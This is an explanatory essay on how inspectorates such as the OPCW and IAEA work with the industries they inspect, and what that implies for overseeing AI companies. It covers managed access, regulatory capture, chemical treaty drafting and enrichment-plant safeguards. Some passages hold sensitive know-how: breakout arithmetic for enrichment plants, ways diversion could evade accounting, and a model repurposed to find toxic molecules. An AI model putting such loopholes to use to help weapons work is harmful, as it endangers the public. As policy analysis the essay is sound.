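# How verification bodies work with the industries they inspect, and what this means for overseeing AI companies

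## What inspectors need from the companies they inspect

Verification means checking whether states or companies follow the rules that apply to them. A verification body, or inspectorate, does this by reviewing data, visiting sites or running tests. Some inspectorates are international. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does similar work for the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Others are national, such as the agencies that certify aircraft. Many of the plants they inspect belong to companies, whose engineers know more about a plant than a visitor can learn in several days. Nearly all inspectorates therefore need help from the people they are checking. Under proposals to inspect the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), inspectors would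 depend on those companies in the same way.

### From rule to response

*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge compliance with an agreement. The process has five steps. Negotiators or legislators set a rule. The state or company reports its relevant activities in a declaration. Inspectors check the declaration, the verification body reaches a finding, and someone with the power to respond does so.

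Negotiators need companies' help when they write the rules. A rule about chemicals has to name the chemicals and the quantities, and many of the people who know which of them turn up in ordinary pesticide production work in industry. UNIDIR also recommends bringing companies in early to hear and, if possible, calm their fears about bad publicity, the loss of trade secrets, and the staff time that a visit takes. Negotiators who consult companies should expect lobbying along with technical help, often from the same person in the same meeting.

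Inspectors depend on the company most for its declaration, which it compiles from its own production logs, invoices and stock records. An outsider who doubts the figures usually has to start with those same records. Cost is one reason inspectorates rely on them. Continuous monitoring of every chemical plant in the world would be extremely expensive, as UNIDIR points out, while declarations, data analysis and random inspections cost far less and work well enough. Nobody expects these methods to catch every violation, but even a modest chance of discovery has some value because it may deter a would-be cheat.

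During the check, inspectors need someone to open the gate, produce the records and explain why a pipe runs where it does. The company should play only a small part in reaching the finding, though an odd reading in a sample may have an innocent explanation that only the plant's chemists can supply. Governments are also involved at this stage, and a United Nations working paper (2024) treats verification as political as well as technical, however objective the data.

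A different institution often handles the response to a violation. The IAEA has no authority to punish anyone, but its board can refer a case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, 2024). The response still depends on the earlier steps. Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, quoted in *Verification, Compliance and Enforcement* (2015), says there is no chance of enforcement without law and impartial evidence.

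### Visits and trade secrets

A routine inspection is a scheduled or randomly chosen visit to a declared site, made without an accusation. Someone who suspects a violation can demand a challenge inspection, in principle of any site. Some treaties let a challenge go ahead unless the members vote to stop it, and others require a vote in favour. Challenges are the most contentious kind of visit, and UNIDIR found in 2003 that they were rare.

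Inspections can expose recipes, process settings and customer lists to outsiders. These are confidential business information, meaning trade secrets and commercial data that a company may lawfully keep from competitors. The usual compromise is managed access, in which the two sides negotiate limits on what inspectors may see, and the inspected side must answer the inspectors' questions in some other way.

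Marlow Fine Chemicals, an invented company, makes pesticide ingredients in eight buildings. Its site is on the declared list because one product needs a chemical that could also be used to make a nerve agent. In an ordinary year, a small team of inspectors comes on an announced date and compares the declared tonnage with delivery notes and tank readings. Then a foreign government alleges that the company is making the nerve agent in building 5 and demands a challenge inspection.

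The chemical treaty's rules for such a visit, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* (reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site), set the timetable. Marlow's government learns the location at least 12 hours before the team reaches the country. Because the site is declared, the government must get the team to the perimeter within 24 hours of its arrival. In a briefing of at most three hours, the plant manager then points out what is sensitive, which in building 5 is a new catalyst and the control settings that make it work.

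Her staff log off the computers, cover the instrument panel and clear the recipes from the office. She asks the inspectors to pick any four of the eight buildings, and they include building 5. Their sample analysis reports only whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present. When they ask what is under the cover, she may leave it on, but her government must then make every reasonable effort to show that the equipment has nothing to do with weapons. She might lift one corner, or let a single inspector look in from the doorway.

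Marlow keeps its catalyst secret and the inspectors get an answer, provided both sides want that outcome. The treaty forbids a state to use these protections to conceal a violation, but when a panel is covered, an inspector still has to judge whether the host made a reasonable effort to explain it. Another weakness is that the host may take up to 108 hours after the team arrives to grant access to an undeclared site. This is why inspectors log the vehicles that leave and may search them.

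Inspectors must also protect confidential information. The IAEA must "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets", and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft AI treaty, cites this clause as a precedent. The confidentiality annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention has the same legal force as the treaty's main articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis*. Engineers can also design inspection equipment to limit what it reveals. Under a 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, inspectors X-rayed missile canisters at a resolution high enough to identify the type of missile but too low to reveal its design.

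### What AI companies could show

Chip makers, cloud providers and AI labs hold most of what an AI inspector would want, and Google is all three. Chip makers design and manufacture the specialised processors that AI models run on. Nvidia is the best-known designer, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC does much of the manufacturing. Chip makers could show how many chips they made and who bought them, and could add features that help locate each chip. Cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft install thousands of chips in data centres and rent out the processing power, or compute. They can show who rents it, how much and for how long, but often not what the customer is computing. AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic train the models. They hold the training code and data, the results of their own safety tests, and the model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training that determine how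 the model behaves.

Some of these holdings are much more sensitive than others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that organisations confidentially declare weights, data and code, and rates declaring who owns compute as less sensitive than declaring how they use it. For data centres, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors go only to the largest clusters and examine randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with remote monitoring, which would be close to the Marlow visit. Many of the technical tools for checking AI declarations do not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that physical access can often replace them, which would make the companies' willingness to admit inspectors matter more.

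### Whom the rules bind

A treaty binds states, so it does not apply to Marlow until the state where the plant stands passes a law. Under the chemical treaty, each member sets up a national authority. An Indian legal text on Indian Kanoon describes how this involves collecting data, continuously and to deadlines, from industrial units all over the country. Even Kiribati, a small Pacific island state, has an act (published by PacLII) that attaches the treaty text and defines who counts as an international inspector. This arrangement can fail at the national level. A panel of government experts reported in the United Nations' *Verification in all its aspects* (2007) that some states have serious problems controlling private actors on their territory. A domestic regulator does not depend on this extra step, because its own country's law binds the company directly.

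The consequences of refusing an inspection depend on the kind of obligation the company has. If it has made only a voluntary promise, it loses only some reputation. If it has signed a contract, the other party, such as a customer or a government buyer, can sue or stop doing business with it, but outsiders usually cannot enforce the contract, and the parties can agree to change it. A statutory duty applies to every company within the law's scope, whether or not the company agrees, and the regulator can fine or prosecute those that refuse. Under a treaty duty backed by national law, foreign governments can also complain if the state does not enforce its own statute. A treaty duty is not always the strongest of the four in practice, because a government can refuse on its company's behalf or leave the treaty.

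### Regulatory capture

The best-known case against trusting regulators who work closely with an industry is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Companies want the state to use its coercive power to subsidise them, keep out new competitors, curb substitute products and fix prices. They often prefer barriers to subsidies, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. Stigler noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since the board's creation in 1938. Companies tend to win such favours because each has a lot at stake, while the ordinary voter has little reason to follow the matter.

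Stigler's statistical evidence was weaker than his thesis. He found that American states in the early 1930s allowed heavier trucks where railway hauls were long and trucks therefore threatened the railways less. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, report a rival explanation, that thinly populated states have long rail hauls and fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger. They add that the deregulation of American airlines and trucking within a decade of his article fits the theory badly. Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", which now means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it oversees rather than the public.

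He was writing mostly about prices and licences. Companies capture inspectorates in less visible ways, probably mainly through control of information. An agency that can learn how a process works only from the company is likely to adopt the company's view of which risks matter. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, an information gap between industry and regulator, and concentrated resources as conditions that favour capture, with digital platforms and AI as prime examples.

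A shared outlook influences inspectors more slowly. Inspectors and plant engineers who have the same training and meet every few months come to find the same things reasonable, even if nobody pays them to. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture need not be corrupt. Inspectorates also hire from industry because the expertise is there, and an inspector who hopes to go back has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. In the extreme case, a regulator hands checks over to the company's own employees, as happened at Boeing.

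### Cooperation with sanctions behind it

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge much of this danger but still defend cooperation. They build on a model from the political scientist John Scholz's 1984 paper *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, in which a company can comply or evade and a regulator can be lenient or punitive. In a single encounter, each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. When they deal with each other repeatedly, the regulator's best strategy is often tit-for-tat, which means starting cooperatively, punishing evasion at once, and forgiving the company as soon as it complies again. This works only if the company cares enough about future dealings to give up a quick gain, and if the punishment is severe enough to matter to it.

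Ayres and Braithwaite turn the idea into an enforcement pyramid. Persuasion is at the base, followed by warning letters, civil fines, criminal prosecution, temporary closure and, at the top, permanent loss of the licence. Regulators spend most of their time on persuasion, and companies listen because the regulator can escalate. The middle levels matter as much as the top, because broadcasters know that an agency whose only penalty is taking a television station off the air will hardly ever use it.

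One argument for a soft approach is that inspectors who arrive as tough law enforcers get fewer tips from people inside the company. Braithwaite, who observed inspections of coal mines and nursing homes, saw managers take an inspector aside, describe a hazard that head office had called too expensive to fix, and ask the inspector to insist on fixing it. But an agency that never punishes probably gets fewer such tips too, because people inside the company have little to gain by siding with it.

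Ayres and Braithwaite themselves stress that the same conditions foster both cooperation and capture. They cite a 1986 study of 96 Australian agencies, which found cooperative enforcement more common where an agency oversaw few companies in a single industry, where the same inspectors kept coming back, and where many of them had worked in that industry. An inspectorate for the leading AI labs would probably fit that description closely. Rotating inspectors is the classic protection against capture, but it also ends the repeated dealings that tit-for-tat depends on.

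Their own remedy is to bring in a third party, such as a trade union or an environmental group, with access to everything the regulator sees, a seat at the negotiations and the right to sue. *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite's later summary of the theory, expects money to capture and corrupt the regulator without one. Such an arrangement is easy to imagine in a unionised factory but much harder to reconcile with managed access, since a company that admits inspectors on a promise of secrecy has not agreed to let a campaign group see the same information. Regulators were more receptive to the pyramid. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, suggests that it appealed to them because it endorsed the professional autonomy they already wanted.

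International inspectorates also have trouble using the enforcement pyramid. They can try persuasion, and they can report a violation to other governments. Only the state where the plant is located can impose the fines, prosecutions and closures that come in between, and that state may own the plant.

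## How the chemical industry helped design its own inspections

The chemical industry is the usual example of an industry that willingly let in international inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and 193 states belong to it. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, sends inspectors into commercial chemical plants. Companies spent years helping diplomats work out how these inspections would be done, and their trade associations then lobbied for ratification.

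### From plant visits to treaty text

The ingredients of chemical weapons are often ordinary goods, which caused trouble for negotiators. Nerve agents contain phosphorus, for instance, and so do many pesticides and flame retardants. Between 1970 and 1972, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute hosted experts from East and West who studied whether tracking phosphorus through a country's industry, known as "phosphorus accountancy", could show that nobody was making nerve agents.

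Some of the answers had to come from people who ran chemical plants. *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2012) describes how the Pugwash movement, a network of scientists working on disarmament, involved them. From 1974 Pugwash organised workshops on chemical disarmament. These included visits to chemical plants in West Germany, the United States and Sweden in the late 1970s, and in the Netherlands, East Germany and elsewhere in the 1980s. Because the workshops were informal, diplomats and engineers could discuss problems that were not yet ready for negotiation.

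In 1989 governments and companies met in Canberra for a conference against chemical weapons. Trapp, who later worked for the OPCW, thinks the conference showed that the world's chemical industry fully supported a global ban, and that this support was critical to ratification in many countries. Around the same time, governments began holding national trial inspections, in which officials acted as inspectors at a working plant and followed the draft rules. These rehearsals reveal problems that a diplomat would not think of, such as how long it takes to find three years of batch records.

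In the United States, the Chemical Manufacturers Association did much of the industry's work on the treaty. Its 193 member companies owned more than 90 percent of the country's capacity for basic chemicals, according to the White House fact sheet *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* (Federation of American Scientists). Industry representatives helped draft the procedures for reporting and inspection and the protections for confidential business information, and companies ran their own tests of the procedures. "We helped write the provisions," the association said. Senator Joe Biden, who led the treaty's supporters at a hearing in April 1997, said company representatives had also helped design the reporting form. He said this short form would be the only reporting obligation for nine in ten of the roughly 2,000 American companies affected (Senate Foreign Relations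 Committee, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1997).

### Why companies wanted the treaty

Chemical companies had a reputation to protect. Iraq used poison gas against Iran in the 1980s, after buying equipment and ingredients from Western suppliers. In early 1989 the public learned that a West German company, Imhausen-Chemie, had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. Honest manufacturers had no good way to prove that they weren't helping to make such weapons, and international inspections offered them one.

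Trade gave American companies a more immediate reason to support the treaty. To put pressure on states that stay outside it, the treaty restricts trade with them in certain chemicals. If the Senate had refused to ratify, American exporters would have faced these restrictions, and the association estimated that they could lose $600 million a year in sales. The United States had itself insisted on the restrictions under Presidents Reagan and Bush, as Biden reminded the committee. Its negotiators had therefore given American companies a strong motive to lobby the Senate.

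The companies also wanted their foreign competitors to face controls as strict as those American exporters already worked under, and the association argued that the treaty would ensure this. These accounts of industry's motives come mostly from people who were campaigning for ratification, but they are plausible because each motive served the companies' own interests.

### The companies that objected

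Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the committee, opposed the treaty and gave its business critics a hearing. He said the manufacturers' association spoke for 191 companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 and perhaps 8,000. A week earlier Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, had told the committee that big companies get along fine with big government, and that their ability to cope with regulation is a barrier to entry for smaller competitors. This is close to Stigler's argument that companies welcome rules that keep newcomers out.

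Kevin Kearns, whose United States Business and Industrial Council represented mid-sized family companies, accepted that the form might take only two and a half hours to fill in. But he said a company might need hundreds of hours to find out whether it had anything to report, when a mistake could bring a $50,000 fine. He estimated that an inspection would cost between $10,000 and $500,000. The publisher Steve Forbes worried more about espionage and warned that the United States would be handing its trade secrets to China and Iran.

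Wayne Spears, who had built up a plastic pipe fittings business with 1,100 employees, told the senators that "there is no way I want some guy coming into my plant". He was delaying an expansion that would have created a couple of hundred jobs because he did not know what he would have to report. He probably would not have had to report anything, since according to Biden the rules exempted plastics companies and, for most chemicals, covered producers but not users. Spears had heard about the treaty from a senator, so the industry's years of consultation had evidently not reached him.

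The critics were right that large companies had done most of the talking, but their claim that small companies would bear the burden was weaker. The White House expected about 1,800 of the 2,000 affected companies to do no more than tick a box for the range of organic chemicals they produced, without naming the chemicals. It thought about 140 companies were likely to face routine inspections and detailed reporting, and many of those belonged to the association that had helped write the rules. The large manufacturers probably weren't seeking a barrier to entry, since they had put most of the burden on themselves. A second trade association, with over 260 mostly small chemical companies, also backed the treaty.

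The Senate approved the treaty nine days after the hearing, by 74 votes to 26, and attached 28 conditions.

### A routine inspection, step by step

The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons and their closest precursors, which have little or no commercial use. Schedule 2 contains precursors with limited commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of some inks that can be turned into mustard gas in one step. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which manufacturers use to make plastics and armies used as a weapon in the First World War. The treaty also covers plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, since some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

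The thresholds and time limits in the table come from the treaty's Verification Annex, and the number of visits comes from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

| Type of plant | Must report above (per year) | Open to routine inspection above | Notice before arrival | Longest visit | Visits in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 (most chemicals) | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours | 49 |
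| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours | 130 |

The OPCW also visited 11 Schedule 1 facilities in 2025. These facilities are allowed to make only small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals, for purposes such as medical research or testing protective equipment.

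Marlow Fine Chemicals, the invented pesticide company that faced a challenge inspection over building 5, also has routine inspections. Suppose it uses 40 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical each year. Both producers and users of Schedule 2 chemicals have to report, so Marlow declares the quantity to its national authority, which passes it to the OPCW. That quantity is also well above the level at which inspectors may visit the plant.

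The OPCW decides how often to visit a Schedule 2 plant by judging the risk that the chemical and the equipment present. It picks Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants largely at random, with some weight for geographical spread. For these two types of plant combined, the treaty limits the visits a country can receive each year to three plus 5 percent of its declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 1,000 such sites would get at most 20 visits a year.

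Marlow learns of the visit two days ahead. The inspectors arrive with government officials, and the plant manager has up to three hours to brief them on the layout, the work in progress and the safety rules. The team then follows a facility agreement, which sets out the areas, equipment and records the inspectors will normally see. Marlow's government negotiated the agreement with the OPCW after the first inspection, with advice from the company.

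The inspectors check whether the declared figures are right, whether any of the chemical is missing, and whether the plant has made anything on Schedule 1. They follow the chemical from the storage tanks along the feed lines to the reactors, which they view from the outside, and compare purchase records with production logs. If they want a sample, Marlow's staff usually draw it while the inspectors watch. The inspectors analyse it on site where possible, and Marlow may keep a duplicate in case of a dispute.

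The inspection team gives the government its preliminary findings in writing within 24 hours of finishing. Within ten days, the team writes a factual report, which may contain only facts relevant to compliance. The government can add comments, and the Director-General of the OPCW must receive the complete file within 30 days of the inspection.

The treaty's Confidentiality Annex governs what happens to Marlow's data afterwards. OPCW staff see confidential information only if their work requires it, and they sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. The Director-General can discipline staff who leak and, in serious cases, lift their immunity so that a national court can try them. Foreign inspectors can therefore be punished for stealing trade secrets, although Forbes had passed on a warning from the judge Robert Bork that they would not be. But under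 the annex, the OPCW is not liable for a breach by its staff, so a company that loses a valuable recipe cannot recover its losses from the organisation.

### How many plants the inspectors reach

Before the pandemic, the OPCW planned 241 industry inspections a year. It cut the plan to 200 for both 2024 and 2025, and completed all 200 of the 2025 inspections, in 39 countries. Member states then approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027 in the budget decision (OPCW, 2025). India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025) says that the return to 241 restores the earlier level and should not count as an increase. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties* welcomes the return to 241.

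The OPCW may not manage even 210. In March 2026 Fernando Arias, then Director-General, warned that poor security, rising travel costs and restrictions in several member states might prevent it from completing the year's plan. The OPCW is also short of money, and 32 member states were behind on their contributions when the budget passed. The inspectorate is small. It had at least 53 inspectors between October 2025 and March 2026, based on the number who took a training course in that period.

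Plants that make unlisted organic chemicals are the least likely to be inspected. In 1997 Biden expected up to 1,800 American companies to report such production. The OPCW made 130 visits to plants of this kind worldwide in 2025. Even if every visit had gone to a different American company, visiting all 1,800 would take about 14 years at that rate. Schedule 2 plants are fewer and are visited much more often. Biden expected fewer than 35 American facilities to fall under the Schedule 2 rules, and the OPCW made 49 Schedule 2 visits worldwide in 2025. This is a reasonable way to use a small staff, though a company that wanted to cheat would notice which plants are rarely visited.

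### What happens when a government can refuse

At the 1997 hearing, Forbes said that if American courts required a criminal search warrant to inspect an unwilling company, other countries would cite this as a precedent for keeping inspectors out, but that if the courts did not, the government would violate the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. Biden replied that there would be no searches without a warrant, and that in some cases an administrative warrant, which is easier to get than a criminal one, would be enough. Congress took the same approach in its 1998 law implementing the treaty, so if an American company refuses a routine inspection, the inspectors will probably return with a court order.

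The American government kept more freedom for itself than it gave its companies. The same law lets the President refuse any inspection in the United States that could threaten national security interests, an exception the treaty does not contain. Even if no president ever uses this power, any other member that wants to turn inspectors away can cite it.

The Senate also ratified the treaty on the condition that no sample taken in the United States may leave the country for analysis. The OPCW normally uses designated laboratories in different countries, so that no state has to trust a rival's chemists. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025) describes how two of these laboratories separately tested battlefield samples that Ukraine had handed over. With an American sample, every laboratory involved would have to be in the country under inspection.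 The condition did not win over critics such as Kearns, who had told the committee that corrupt countries would find covert ways to obtain samples anyway.

Challenge inspections were supposed to catch what routine visits miss, but there is no public record of any member state requesting one. A government that requests a challenge inspection has to accuse another state openly, may have to reveal its intelligence, and looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. It may also expect a challenge in return. Members have preferred gentler procedures even for grave allegations. Arias told them in March 2026 that claims of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war were of serious concern, but the states involved were still discussing the matter between themselves, and the OPCW has no authority to act on its own initiative in such a case. The rules on managed access, which industry had cared about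 so much, have therefore never been tested in a real dispute.

Syria, where the weapons programme belonged to the state, shows how much the inspectors depend on a government's goodwill. The OPCW verified the destruction of the weapons that Syria declared after joining in 2013, but reported for years that the declaration was incomplete. Since President Assad's government fell in December 2024, the inspectors have visited undeclared sites and collected tens of thousands of documents. In January 2026 they went to a military base to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders, which they had asked the Syrian authorities to keep in place, and learned on arrival that the cylinders had been removed, reportedly to a scrapyard. By March 2026 they had resolved only 7 of the 26 problems they had found in the declaration. The Syrian state news agency reported that the current Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior,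 nevertheless praised Syria's cooperation in November 2026 (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

### Did industry weaken the rules?

The chemical industry narrowed the inspections. Biden credited the companies' help for the thresholds and exemptions, which he saw as a strength. The rules exempt oil refineries, explosives makers, polymer producers, and plants that make organic chemicals by biological processes, such as breweries. Companies that only use Schedule 3 chemicals do not have to report them. The five days' notice and one-day limit for most visits also favor plant managers over inspectors.

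Most of these concessions probably did little to weaken the inspections. Refineries are poorly suited to making nerve agent, and a small staff that had to inspect breweries would have less time for plants that handle weapons precursors. The exemption for biological processes looks less safe now, because chemistry and biology overlap more than they did in the 1990s.

The reliance on lists of chemicals is a bigger weakness. In February 2026 five European governments announced that the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in South American frogs. The treaty bans the use of any toxic chemical to harm people, including epibatidine, but epibatidine is not on the schedules that tell companies what to declare. Arias had warned members in November 2025 that science now makes it possible to produce new toxic chemicals without any verification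 by the OPCW. Companies like lists because they make obligations predictable, but it is hard to blame industry alone for them, since inspectors also need to know what to look for.

The companies' involvement also produced rules that plants could follow and that a trade association told the Senate it accepted. According to Trapp, chemical companies opened their plants and training facilities to new inspectors after the treaty took effect. Drug makers were much more hostile to inspections under the biological weapons treaty, which still has no inspectorate.

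Industry's part in the drafting seems to have made inspections narrower and much easier to carry out. Governments did more than industry to weaken them. Congress gave the President a veto over inspections and barred samples from leaving the country, while member states pay for only about 200 inspections a year and have never used challenge inspections. Routine visits mostly test whether a cooperative company has filled in its forms correctly, so the record gives less reassurance about companies with something to hide.

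### The OPCW turns to AI companies

The OPCW is now trying to build a similar relationship with AI developers. In October 2024, it and Morocco held a conference in Rabat that drew 190 participants from governments, universities, the chemical industry and elsewhere. A working group of 15 experts, some from technology and chemical companies, then spent 2025 studying what AI means for the treaty. The OPCW published the group's findings as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

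In the report, the experts recommend that the inspectorate use software to convert declarations into machine-readable text, translate them and extract the figures, with a specialist approving every record. The OPCW could then search for inconsistencies between declarations, which would be useful for plants that inspectors rarely visit. It would first have to recruit data scientists and software engineers.

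The working group also discusses how AI could help someone make a weapon. In one widely cited experiment, researchers changed the settings of a commercial drug-discovery model so that it searched for toxic molecules. It generated tens of thousands that it predicted to be very toxic, some related to known chemical weapons. Making a usable weapon takes much more than a prediction, but other software can plan how to make a molecule, and might find a route that avoids every chemical on the schedules. Some laboratories also let customers run automated experiments over the internet without handling the ingredients. Inspectors who look for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment would see only part of such a project. More of the evidence would be in the records of software companies and remote laboratories, which could show who logged in and what they requested.

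For this reason the OPCW experts want the organisation to keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, and to pay special attention to those whose tools anyone can use without a check. They want it to explain the treaty to these companies and encourage safeguards, such as verifying who the users are, blocking attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and testing models for dangerous abilities before release. They also recommend partnerships with AI developers more broadly, and a list of warning signs, such as unusual patterns of queries, that national authorities could use. An earlier OPCW note (2025) also raised concerns about cyberattacks on chemical plants.

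All of this depends on companies being willing to take part. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering*, points out that the OPCW cannot make a company in San Francisco hand over its safety tests or consult the organisation before releasing a model. Anthropic has advertised for a manager to handle chemical weapons risks, and OpenAI reportedly posted a similar job. Sofi compares people in these jobs to treaty inspectors who answer only to their own company.

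The OPCW has no direct power over AI companies or chemical companies, and it can inspect Marlow only because national law backs the treaty. No comparable law requires AI companies to open their models to inspection, although a company that knowingly helped someone build a chemical weapon would be breaking the law in any country that has implemented the treaty properly. American chemical manufacturers also stood to lose export sales if their country stayed outside the treaty. An AI company faces no comparable loss if it ignores the OPCW's invitation.

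## How nuclear inspectors check enrichment plants without learning their secrets

A chemical company may cover its control panel during an inspection to protect its profits, but the hidden equipment at a uranium enrichment plant is also a security risk, because a state that learns how to build it can make material for nuclear weapons. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge designs from Urenco, a British-German-Dutch enrichment company, and took them to Pakistan. He later passed designs and parts to Iran, according to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*. The IAEA therefore has to check what an enrichment plant produces while learning as little as possible about its machines.

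Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and weapon designers want about 90 percent or more. A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride, a gas, so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts outwards, leaving the gas near the centre richer in uranium-235. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers connect many of them in stages to form a cascade. Steel cylinders supply the feed gas, which leaves the cascade as enriched product and depleted tails. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on what the operator feeds in and how the pipes connect the cascades.

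### How fast a fuel plant could make bomb material

Engineers state a plant's capacity in separative work, which measures the effort of sorting uranium into a richer part and a poorer part. The unit is the kilogram or tonne, although separative work is not the weight of anything. To calculate it, they give each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on x, the fraction that is uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

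The separative work is the total value of the product and tails minus the total value of the feed.

Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016), in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, take one bomb's worth to be 26.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 94 percent. That contains about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which the IAEA calls a significant quantity. They estimate that making it from 8 tonnes of natural uranium takes roughly 5 tonnes of separative work, and the formula agrees:

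| Material | Uranium (kg) | Uranium-235 | Value per kg | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 8,000 | 0.711% | 4.869 | 38,951 |
| Product | 26.9 | 94% | 2.421 | 65 |
| Tails | 7,973.1 | 0.396% | 5.483 | 43,716 |

Adding the product and tails and subtracting the feed gives 4.8 tonnes of separative work for one bomb. A plant with a capacity of 4,000 tonnes a year, enough to fuel about 30 large reactors, does about 11 tonnes a day, so in principle it could do that work in about 11 hours. If it started with 0.6 tonnes of its own 5 percent product, it would need only 1.2 tonnes of separative work, which would take less than three hours. A company that makes reactor fuel has therefore already done about three quarters of the work of making bomb material.

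No real plant could switch this quickly. The operator would have to re-pipe cascades built for low enrichment, wait for the gas to settle and accept a lot of waste. In a more realistic scenario from Goldston and colleagues, the operator converts one of the plant's eight units and feeds it with low-enriched uranium from the other seven. The conversion might take only days. With ten days' production already in stock, the plant could then make enough uranium for 17 bombs in a month.

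The traditional check is accounting. Inspectors weigh and sample cylinders to see whether all the uranium that went in has come out, and they account for uranium-235 separately. They take a full inventory once a year, which can take ten inspectors a week at a large plant, and many plants also have monthly checks. The IAEA aims to detect within a year if 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium goes missing, and within a month if a plant produces 25 kilograms in highly enriched uranium. An operator who began converting a unit to make highly enriched uranium the day after a monthly visit might have enough for several bombs before the next one.

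Accounting also covers only the cylinders the operator declares. If staff secretly attach an extra cylinder of natural uranium and remove the resulting product and tails, the books still balance.

### The dispute over the centrifuge halls

To rule out these scenarios, inspectors had to enter the halls where the centrifuges stand, and the operators did not want them there. In *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an interview transcript from the American national laboratory PNNL, a former IAEA official recalls that inspectors asked to enter Urenco's plant at Almelo in the Netherlands and were refused. He says they could work outside the halls, but that this gave no assurance that the plant was not enriching to higher levels. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker 2017) uses government documents to describe how such disagreements delayed a standard approach for more than a decade.

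The Hexapartite Safeguards Project began in November 1980 with six countries that held centrifuge technology: Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. The IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate, also took part. The three countries behind Urenco struggled to agree even with each other. By late 1981 the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors over the Almelo plant. Joint ownership of Urenco probably slowed the talks, but Walker argues that it also protects against proliferation, and that this protection was worth more than a quicker settlement.

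The project ended in early 1983 with a compromise officially called "limited-frequency unannounced access" (Menzel, *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*). Inspectors could not enter the halls whenever they liked, but operators agreed to admit them within two hours of a request, either during a scheduled inspection or on a random day. For plants with a capacity of up to about 1,000 tonnes a year, the project expected 4 to 12 visits a year to the halls and 12 to 15 to the rest of the plant (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, 2006).

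The practice had changed little by 2009. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009), which draws on the IAEA's internal manual, gives a figure of 4 to 14 hall visits a year, still with about two hours' notice. Some countries did not allow visits at night, at weekends or on holidays, which limited when random visits could take place.

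Inside the hall, inspectors compare the pipes with reference photographs, which stay at the plant in a cabinet sealed by both the IAEA and the national authority. They look for cylinders that should not be there and for new pipes that join cascades in series. They also wipe surfaces to check for traces of highly enriched uranium, a method the IAEA has used since 1996.

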